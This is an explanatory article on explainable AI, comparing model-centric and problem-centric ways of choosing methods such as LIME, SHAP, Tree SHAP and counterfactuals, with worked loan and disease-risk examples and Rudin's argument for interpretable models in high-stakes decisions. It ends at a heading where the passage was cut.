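# Model-centric versus problem-centric explainability

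## What explanation methods do and how they are usually sorted

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to show people how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. It has produced many methods, and anyone who wants to explain a model has to pick one. A common approach, called model-centric, is to choose based on the type of model and how much of its inner workings are accessible. The problem-centric approach starts with how the explanation will be used, which includes the question someone has asked, who that person is, what decision depends on the answer, and what law applies. The two approaches can lead to different explanations of the same prediction, and researchers disagree about which should come first.

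### Why a trained model may need explaining

A model, in this sense, is a rule that turns inputs into an output, such as an applicant's finances into a credit score. According to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021), people formulate the prediction task and collect examples with known answers, and a learning algorithm then searches for the rule that performs best. With many inputs, the parts of that rule can interact in ways that no short description captures. A single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning. People call such a model a black box, even when they can inspect every number in it.

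An explanation can show that a model with good test results relies on a bad rule. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset and would have failed on posts from anywhere else.

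That is a developer's reason for wanting an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give three reasons for the person affected by a decision: to understand why it came out as it did, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others distinguish them, though not always in the same way. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, uses "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision.

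### The three axes

Surveys usually sort explanation methods along three axes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI that reads tissue slides, calls them stage, type and scope, where "type" means the range of models a method applies to.

Explanation methods can be sorted by stage, meaning when the explanation arises. An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms, needs no separate explanation step because its designers kept it simple enough to read. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. Permutation feature importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, runs the model again and records how much its error grows. This procedure works on decision trees as well as neural networks, so a model with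 a post-hoc explanation is not necessarily a black box. A model can also have a readable form and still be hard to understand. In a linear formula with hundreds of features, a person can read any one coefficient but cannot take in the whole. *Methods Overview* reserves the term "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, "if at all".

Applicability describes what a method needs from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including one whose internals a vendor keeps secret. A model-specific method uses the internals of one class of model, such as the gradients of a neural network or the split points of a tree. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) points out that reading an intrinsically interpretable model also counts as model-specific. The axes are therefore not quite as independent as some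 taxonomies present them.

Model-agnostic methods take a sample of data, alter it, collect the model's predictions on the altered data, and aggregate them. A developer can therefore replace the model and keep the same kind of explanation. Carrillo and colleagues warn that these methods can run slowly on complex models and that their results vary with the sample.

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Neither can replace the other, because a feature can matter a great deal overall but play no part in a particular prediction, or the reverse. Other explanations cover a group of similar cases, and some methods build a global explanation by collecting local explanations of well-chosen examples.

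### The main kinds of method

Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. For a text, the result is often shown as highlighted words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the main families of methods for computing these scores: deleting or masking parts of the input and observing the output, following gradients, fitting a local surrogate, and calculating Shapley values.

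A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a surrogate near one case. It makes altered copies of the case, for instance by removing words, runs the original model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

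L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the original model, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in the neighbourhood that π marks out, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's illustration, a doctor sees that a model predicted flu because of "sneeze" and "headache", with "no fatigue" counting against.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), also produces attributions. It divides the difference between a given prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. A feature's effect can depend on which other features are already in the calculation, so SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages the effect over all possible orders of adding features.

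Gradient methods use calculus to measure how sensitive a model's output is to each input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast an image classifier's score for a class changes as each pixel changes. Plotting these gradients gives a saliency map, which shows the pixels where a small change moves the score most. This takes one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network in 2016 because it had to run the network on thousands of altered images.

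A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. The lender can give this explanation without revealing how the model works internally.

Some methods explain by pointing to data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts influence functions from statistics to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. Other methods pick out prototypes, which are typical examples, and criticisms, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as unrepresentative examples.

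| Method | Stage | Applicability | Scope | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tree or sparse linear formula | Intrinsic | Model-specific | Both | The model itself |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | Weights of a simple model fitted near one case |
| SHAP | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic, with faster versions for some model classes | Local | Each feature's share of the distance from the average prediction |
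| Saliency map | Post-hoc | Model-specific | Local | A sensitivity score for each pixel |
| Counterfactual | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | A changed input with a different output |
| Influence functions | Post-hoc | Model-specific (needs gradients) | Local | The training examples behind a prediction |
| Prototypes and criticisms | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Mostly global | Typical and untypical examples |

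Language models have brought new forms of explanation that are harder to place in such a table. Besides highlighted words, Sun studies free-text explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. In these two forms, the model that makes the prediction may also write the explanation.

### A refused loan

A very small model is enough to show how two methods can part company. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

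score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and the bank refuses. The average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 8, and scores 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2.

The applicant wants to know why they were refused. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Income therefore gets 0.04 × (30 − 50) = −0.8, and debt gets −0.10 × (10 − 8) = −0.2. Income accounts for four fifths of the 1.0 drop from the average score of 1.2 to the applicant's 0.2, and debt for the rest.

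Paying off debt can get an applicant approved, although one who read this might conclude that debt hardly matters. If the applicant cuts the debt from 10 to 2 and income stays at 30, the score becomes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the bank approves. Raising income from 30 to 50 with the debt unchanged also brings the score to 1.0 (2.0 − 1.0), as does an income of 40 with a debt of 6.

Both explanations are correct, but they make different comparisons. The attribution compares this applicant with the average one, and since the applicant's debt is only 2 above average, debt can account for little of the difference. The counterfactual compares the applicant with the approval line and can reduce debt far below the average. The gradient gives another ranking, because a thousand less debt changes the score two and a half times as much as a thousand more income.

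The counterfactual also depends on how one measures "a small change". Reducing debt is the smaller change in money (8, against 20 for income), but raising income is the smaller change in proportion (a rise of two thirds, against a fall of four fifths for debt). Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the circumstances of the case, including what the person can change, and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one.

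A bank's decision is also different from its score. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares SHAP with counterfactuals in three case studies and shows that a feature with a large importance weight for a prediction may have no effect on the resulting decision. In the loan formula, for example, an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 20 has an attribution of −1.2 for debt, six times that of the refused applicant, but scores 2.0. The bank approves the loan, and would also have approved it if the applicant had no debt.

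The bank could arguably just publish its formula instead of using these methods. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A patient applicant could work out the counterfactuals from the formula and the approval line, and the attributions if given the averages too, but would still have to know which calculation to do.

### Faithfulness

Both loan explanations are correct in the sense that they are faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations will produce sentences that sound right but may have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.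 In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. Sun treats utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

Faithfulness has no single agreed test. For a surrogate, one can count how often it gives the same output as the original model. For an attribution, one can erase the highest-scoring features, which should change the output if they mattered. One can also alter the input slightly and check whether the explanation stays similar when the output does. These tests rest on assumptions that may not hold. Judging a heat map by erasure, for example, assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently.

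Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to explain a complex model faithfully on every input, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They prefer to assess how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs rather than declare it faithful or unfaithful. They write that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be verified. Their example is attention, a set of internal weights in language models that some researchers took to be an explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

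In the loan case, the formula is linear and every calculation is exact. With a larger model, some methods are easier to check than others. Anyone can test a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. An attribution from LIME or SHAP is usually an estimate. *Methods Overview* calls such methods "a kind of 'model'" on top of the model and suggests that this may make them less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

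### The dispute

Does the model decide which explanation to give, or does the problem?

The model limits which explanation methods can be used. Gradient-based methods need access to a network's internals, and a collection of decision trees allows a fast calculation of SHAP values that other models do not. Ramachandram and colleagues write that model-specific techniques are generally more precise. They present the three axes as a way to help practitioners find a tool for their use case, so sorting methods by model need not mean ignoring how they will be used.

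Critics think it often does in practice. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) calls traditional XAI methods "predominantly model-centric" and objects that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, or stable but uninformative. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a persistent gap between researchers' technical objectives and users' goals, and recommends tying each method to a narrower, better-defined use.

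The loan example partly supports the critics, because the bank knows everything about its model and still can't determine from that whether to send the applicant the attribution or the counterfactual. But the example is an easy case for them, with two features and a linear formula, so every method is exact and needs almost no computation. With a large neural network, the bank could know the applicant's question and still not know which method will answer it reliably, so the type of model matters much more. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the model or the question should narrow the choice of methods first. Some of it is more fundamental, and is about whether one general-purpose method can serve many questions at all.

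"Problem-centric" describes a family of views with no single founding text and no shared label. *MetaExplainer* (2025) refers to user-centred explanations, and *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) has its label in the title. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) starts from an explanation's functional role, meaning how someone will use it. Innani and colleagues call their approach task-driven. They match methods to five clinical questions and reject the idea of a universal best method. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats a technique as a means to an end, and the end depends on the topic and on the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the model. Some of these works focus most on the person and others on the task, which can lead to different explanations, since a clinician's task may call for one that no patient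 would want to read.

"Model-centric" needs even more care, because authors also use it for other contrasts. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) classes SHAP as model-centric, unlike methods that look for patterns in the training data. In *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021) call SHAP and LIME data-centric and use "model-centric" for a technique that applies formal logic to the trained model.

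## The case for choosing by model type

People who choose an explanation method by model type first consider which methods can run on the model. Suppose a hospital buys a cancer-detection program from a vendor that keeps the program's internals secret. The hospital's pathologists can feed in slides and read the results, but they can't use a method that needs gradients, however well it would answer their question. Innani and colleagues recommend different methods for showing where on a slide a model focused, depending on the user's access. For users with access to the network's internals, they recommend Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map. For closed vendor models, they recommend LIME or RISE. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records how the output changes.

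Choosing by model type also relies on facts a developer knows from the start, such as whether the model is a collection of decision trees or a neural network and whether the weights are available. Finding out what a loan applicant or a surgeon needs from an explanation can take interviews and trials.

### The argument for model-agnostic methods

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. The same year, their paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* argued more generally for separating the explanation from the model. The usual way to get an explanation at the time was to use only models that people can read, which they thought sacrificed too much accuracy. To judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, for example, a model has to handle a large vocabulary and words that change each other's meaning, as "not" does. They doubted that a short list of rules could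 do this well. Supporters of intrinsically interpretable models dispute how often such a sacrifice is necessary. A model-agnostic method avoids it, because the team can pick the most accurate model and explain it afterwards.

A model-agnostic method also lets the team replace the model later without making users learn a new kind of explanation. If a company uses a rule list instead, its users learn to read rule lists, and they have to learn another kind of explanation if the company switches to a better kind of model.

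Models are also easier to compare when the same method explains them. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two classifiers judged whether the sentence "This is not bad" is positive or negative. One is a simple statistical model that works on single words. The other is a neural network whose input is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. LIME explains both with the same kind of bar chart of word weights. The network classifies the sentence as positive, and its chart gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad" because only the two words together lead to that prediction. A person could not have compared the models by looking inside them, since one contains word weights and the other contains numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

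Model-agnostic methods also help outsiders. A regulator who can submit inputs to a company's model and read the outputs can run LIME on it without seeing the code, then run the same test on a competitor's model. But these methods query the model many times. Innani and colleagues report that RISE needs thousands of runs per tissue slide. A company that charges for each query or caps the number could make such an audit very expensive or slow.

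Part of the argument is that users need different explanations. Some want to know what counted in favour of a prediction, others what counted against it or what would have changed it. They also differ in how much detail they can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. If the explanation is separate from the model, a developer can fit it to each user without changing the model. On this point, the leading advocates of model-agnostic methods argue much as the critics of model-centric choice do.

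In *Clash of the Explainers*, Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023) combine the two ideas in a proposed system that chooses an explanation method for a particular stakeholder. The system stores facts about the person and the available methods, treats reasons for and against each method as arguments that can attack one another, and keeps the methods whose arguments survive. In their example, an estate agency has to explain a predicted house price to the seller. The system uses only post-hoc, model-agnostic methods, so the agency can use it with any model. Methnani and colleagues say the design still needs a study with real users, but it shows how a choice that begins with the person can depend on an earlier choice about the model.

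Ribeiro and colleagues concede that treating a model as a black box has several weaknesses. A complex model may use the same feature differently in different cases, so its local explanations can seem to contradict each other. A user's corrections are harder to feed back into the model. Some domains may also require an exact explanation for legal or ethical reasons, and using a black box there could be unacceptable or even illegal.

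### What model-specific methods gain

A model-agnostic method has to estimate from outside what a model-specific method can sometimes calculate. Shapley values are a good test of this difference, because people can compute them in both ways. For a model with *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*M* − |S| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. Here |S| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(S) is the prediction one would expect from knowing only those features. The second bracket is therefore the change that comes from learning feature *i* as well. The first bracket is a weight: the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

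Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, describe a small decision tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 20, so a patient with both symptoms has 60 points above the average to divide between them. Someone who knows about only one of the symptoms expects a risk of 40. Whichever symptom is considered first therefore adds 20 points, and the other adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online participants to divide the 60 points as they saw fit, the equal split was the most common answer.

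The order matters more in their second tree, which is the same except that a cough adds 10 to the risk, with or without a fever. The patient's risk is now 90 and the average is 25. An older method for trees, due to Ando Saabas, uses only the order in which the tree splits on the symptoms. The first tree splits on fever first, and the method gives cough 40 points. The second splits on cough first, and the method gives cough only 25, although its effect has grown. The Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35. So a method can be model-specific and fast and still give misleading scores.

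The Shapley formula is slow to compute for models with many features because it uses every possible set of features. Two features form four sets, and each additional feature doubles the number, so a model with 100 features has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every model as the number of features grows. Model-agnostic algorithms sample the sets instead of using them all. Kernel SHAP, for example, runs the model on some of the sets and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression. The estimates change somewhat from run to run.

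For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a way to do the whole sum quickly, called Tree SHAP. It relies on the fact that a tree asks only a few questions on the way to any one leaf, the end point that holds a prediction. A feature that does not appear on that path cannot affect what happens there. The algorithm in effect sends all the sets of features down the tree at once:

1. At a question about, say, income, the sets that include income follow the branch that matches the applicant.
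2. The sets that leave out income go down both branches, in proportion to the number of training cases that went each way.
3. The algorithm never lists the sets. It records what proportion of them reaches each point in the tree, and keeps a separate record for each size of set, because the weights in the formula depend on size.
4. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to divide the leaf's contribution among the features on the path.

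Many practical models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. A feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately. With *M* features and *T* trees that have at most *L* leaves and a depth of *D*, the running time falls from the order of *TL*2ᴹ to *TLD*². For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, it falls from roughly 10³⁶ steps to 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of such a model in 0.08 seconds.

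"Exact" needs a qualification, because *v*(S) can be defined in more than one way. If the refused loan applicant's debt is unknown, one could fill it in with the debts of all the bank's other applicants, or only with those of applicants who have a similar income. The two methods can lead to different Shapley values for the same prediction. The original Tree SHAP approximates the second method, using the proportions of training cases at each split. Its sum over the sets is exact, but the quantity it sums is an approximation. Another version, called interventional Tree SHAP, uses the first method and gives exact values for whatever reference cases the user supplies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes Tree SHAP as exact and lists both versions.

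Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms for Shapley values and record whether each one is biased, meaning wrong on average, and whether its results vary by chance. Five of them show what the type of model changes:

| Algorithm | Works on | How it fills in unknown features | Biased | Varies by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any model | From reference cases | No, or only slightly with small samples | Yes |
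| Linear SHAP | Linear models | From reference cases | No | No |
| Interventional Tree SHAP | Trees | From reference cases | No | No |
| Original Tree SHAP | Trees | From proportions at each split | Yes | No |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | From reference cases | Yes | No |

Model-specific algorithms have the clearest advantage for linear models and trees, where they give a precise answer almost at once. The choice is harder for neural networks. Deep SHAP is fast and repeatable, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it an "empirical heuristic" for complex networks. Kernel SHAP is slower and noisier, but more runs reduce its noise, whereas running Deep SHAP for longer does not remove its bias. So model-specific methods are not always more accurate, and users need to know the type of model to know what they would be giving up. These comparisons also don't show whether a Shapley value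 is the right thing to compute, since even an exact attribution would not tell the refused applicant how to get the loan.

### How reviewers sort methods now

Recent reviews still sort explanation methods by model type. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify methods for language models by the type of transformer, the network design behind most of these models. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as GPT-4 produce text one piece at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 do both. They offer this classification as practical guidance for selecting a method because, they argue, each type processes information differently. Some methods do fit only one type. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning, for instance, requires a model that can generate text. But their overview lists eight methods for each type,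 always including two feature attribution methods, so the type of transformer affects how feature attribution is done more than whether it is possible.

In computational pathology, Innani and colleagues rule out some methods based on the model's inputs as well as on access. They would keep SHAP for models whose inputs a pathologist can interpret, such as cell densities or gland counts. Many slide models instead take embeddings of small image patches. SHAP could score each number in an embedding, but no pathologist could interpret the result. Computing time limits the choice further. Some of the more faithful methods can take hours on a single slide, and Innani and colleagues say this pushes most researchers towards quicker, less faithful ones.

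Their review also shows the limits of sorting by model. Its recommendations start from the clinical question rather than the taxonomy, then use the model's architecture and the setting to narrow the options.

### Taxonomies that disagree

Critics first complain that the taxonomies are inconsistent with each other. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to building a taxonomy. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they extract information from a model, for example by altering the input or by using the model's structure. Others sort them by result, such as a set of feature scores, a surrogate or an example. A third group uses the conceptual axes of stage, applicability and scope, and a fourth combines all three approaches.

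The same method can therefore be classified under several labels. The eleven papers variously call LIME a surrogate model, "explanation by simplification" and a feature-importance method. The first two labels mean the same thing, and the third is also accurate, because LIME fits a surrogate and reports its weights as feature scores. A newcomer couldn't tell this from the labels. Speith points out that LIME could plausibly go into all four categories that the diagrams of the mixed taxonomies present as alternatives.

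Some taxonomies differ in where they place a method, not just in what they call the categories. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are two attribution methods for neural networks. Speith reports that McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a method that alters the input and integrated gradients as one that uses gradients. Samek and Müller instead put DeepLIFT with the methods that use the network's structure and integrated gradients with those that alter the input. Both classifications have some basis. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path of altered inputs, from a baseline to the actual case. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the actual case with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers. Each method uses both altered inputs and the network's structure, so a taxonomy that allows only one label per method leaves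 out part of how it works.

These errors damage the case for choosing by model type less than they may seem to, because nobody in this dispute doubts that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients need access to the network. Stage, applicability and scope were the only distinctions Speith found to be common across the papers. Speith's sample was also small and, as Speith acknowledges, not systematic. But one of the errors does concern the model. Two of the mixed taxonomies place local and visual explanations only under model-agnostic methods. A saliency map is local, visual and model-specific, so someone who relied on either taxonomy to choose a method for an image network could miss a family of suitable methods.

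Speith also argues that taxonomies that sort by how a method works suit people who develop new methods, while the conceptual axes suit people who want an overview of the field. For people choosing a method for an application, Speith recommends sorting by result, because they usually have a good idea of what kind of explanation the users need. Critics of model-centric choice say something similar. The conceptual axes can still help with this choice, because they can be linked to what different stakeholders need. According to work Speith cites, a person affected by a decision is likely to want a local explanation, while a developer may prefer a model-specific one to explore the model's internals.

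### An inventory or a guide

Defenders of taxonomies can answer that critics expect the wrong thing from a taxonomy, which is meant to list the available methods and what each one needs, so that users can choose according to their problem. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, merged the categories of more than 50 surveys into one scheme. They agree that a thorough analysis of the use case is essential and leave it to others, but they claim that it cannot succeed alone. For example, a hospital can require a method that works without access to the model's internals, or one that gives the user little to read, only if somebody has recorded which methods have those properties.

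This reply fits how Innani and colleagues use their own taxonomy. It is less convincing as a defence of taxonomies in general, because many of them, including Schwalbe and Finzel's, are also meant to help practitioners choose. An inventory must also be accurate to be useful, and Speith's examples show that two taxonomies can classify the same method differently.

Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy, which keeps stage, applicability and scope, and adds how a method works, what it produces and in what format. A method may have several labels on the same axis, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature scores. The second is a searchable database that applies this taxonomy to as many methods as possible. An earlier proposal of this kind, by Sokol and Flach, is thorough but hard to take in at a glance because it describes methods on more than 30 dimensions.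 A filterable database would avoid that problem.

The third remedy is a decision tree that leads the user to a method. Its first question might be whether the system already exists or whether developers can still design one that is explainable from the start. Speith suggests separate trees for different areas, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. This remedy comes closest to a compromise between the two approaches because it combines questions about the model with questions about its use. The review only sketches the tree, so there are no results showing that people who follow one choose better methods.

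### How researchers choose in practice

In practice, people often choose for simpler reasons. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could give more than one reason for picking a particular method. 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% said it was popular. Only 29.4% said rigorous research supported it, and 23.5% mentioned an interface that was easy for the end user. Feature attribution was by far the most common class of method, but those who used it named 16 techniques. Almost a quarter of respondents said they had not known which method to choose.

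These percentages are rough because the survey had so few respondents. The 29.4% who cited research are ten people. About seven in ten respondents worked in academia, so the survey is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. The reported answers also omit the two reasons most relevant here, "it suited my type of model" and "it answered the user's question", so they don't show how many people choose in either way. The type of model may still have influenced choices indirectly, because a method that comes with good software for a popular kind of model is easy to implement for anyone who has that model. For example, Lundberg and colleagues built Tree SHAP into two widely used tree packages, XGBoost and LightGBM.

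Moshkovitz and colleagues also collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By this count, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% tested whether their explanations were faithful, and 11% included a study with users. A further question was whether the paper formally defined explainability, and 11% did.

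The authors checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. That sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If one answer in eight is wrong, it is still true that most of the papers proposed new methods, but a figure of 11% could be far off. The question about user studies is simple, though, and the share of papers with user studies was similar at all the conferences, between 9% and 11%. In smaller samples from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference, it was nearly 20%. The survey did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the finding is about machine-learning research, where most of the well-known methods come from.

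Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before settling what they are for and how to judge them. They want researchers to prioritize definitions, properties and evaluation. They do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that improving predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear measure of progress, which explainability lacks. This reply is strong against methods that promise to help users, but weaker against Tree SHAP, whose speed and accuracy anyone can measure against the Shapley formula.

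They end with a checklist for papers on explainability:

- The paper defines precisely what its explanations are meant to achieve, and for whom.
- An experiment could prove its claims wrong.
- It tests whether the explanations are faithful to the model.
- It describes a concrete use in the real world.
- It evaluates the explanations in that setting, with people.

Most of the list concerns the use, and none of it concerns the type of model. But the list is for researchers writing papers. A bank or hospital that has to explain a model now would still need to find out which existing methods will run on that model.

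## The case for using only interpretable models when stakes are high

Courts and hospitals could avoid needing an explanation method by using models that people can understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that they should use such models whenever a wrong decision could seriously harm someone. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who later co-wrote the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She argues that explaining such a model encourages people to keep using it when they could have a better one.

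### Problems with explaining a black box

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a separate model that approximates the black box. A surrogate can't match the black box in every case, because then it would be a readable version of the same model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

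A court could check whether a surrogate model agrees with the original about a particular defendant, but the two might agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, and that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear surrogate could therefore use race to compensate for errors in how it models the effects of age and criminal history, even if COMPAS ignores race.

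Other explanations are too incomplete to help. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Each map shows which part of the image the network uses, but not how the network uses it.

An explanation also gives people a second model to check when something goes wrong, and the first may already be too complicated to use reliably. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on their form. COMPAS also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to do that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and they would see it in a readable model.

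The fidelity argument works best against surrogates. It doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which anyone can check directly, but Rudin objects to those for a different reason. A refused loan applicant needs to know which change would be easiest for them, but the bank doesn't know whether that is saving money or getting a better-paid job. The applicant may not know either until they try. With an interpretable model, they could work out the effect of any change they were considering.

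### A rule list and a scoring table

Rudin's best-known example of an alternative to COMPAS is a model that fits on an index card. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
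3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates on the Broward County data, meaning that they correctly flag about the same share of people who are later arrested and wrongly flag about the same share of those who aren't.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

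share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without trying them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Because the algorithm proves that its list is the best of its kind, developers who get a poor result know that short rule lists don't suit the data. With an ordinary decision-tree algorithm, they couldn't tell whether the poor result came from the form of the model or from the search.

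Doctors have long used scoring tables, which give points for a few facts about a patient and convert the total into a risk. RiskSLIM, another algorithm from Rudin's group, learns such tables from data, using only whole-number points. Rudin describes a five-line table that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests and one point for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. The other two lines add points for other details of the arrest record.

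| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a risk of 26.9%. A judge can add up the score in court and see that the table leaves out the seriousness of the crime.

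COMPAS is an odd comparison for these models because it is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts gain little accuracy from a secret tool with 130 inputs, but it can't show that three rules would match a good neural network. Rudin also cites two studies of reoffending in which interpretable models did about as well as standard machine learning.

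### The Rashomon set

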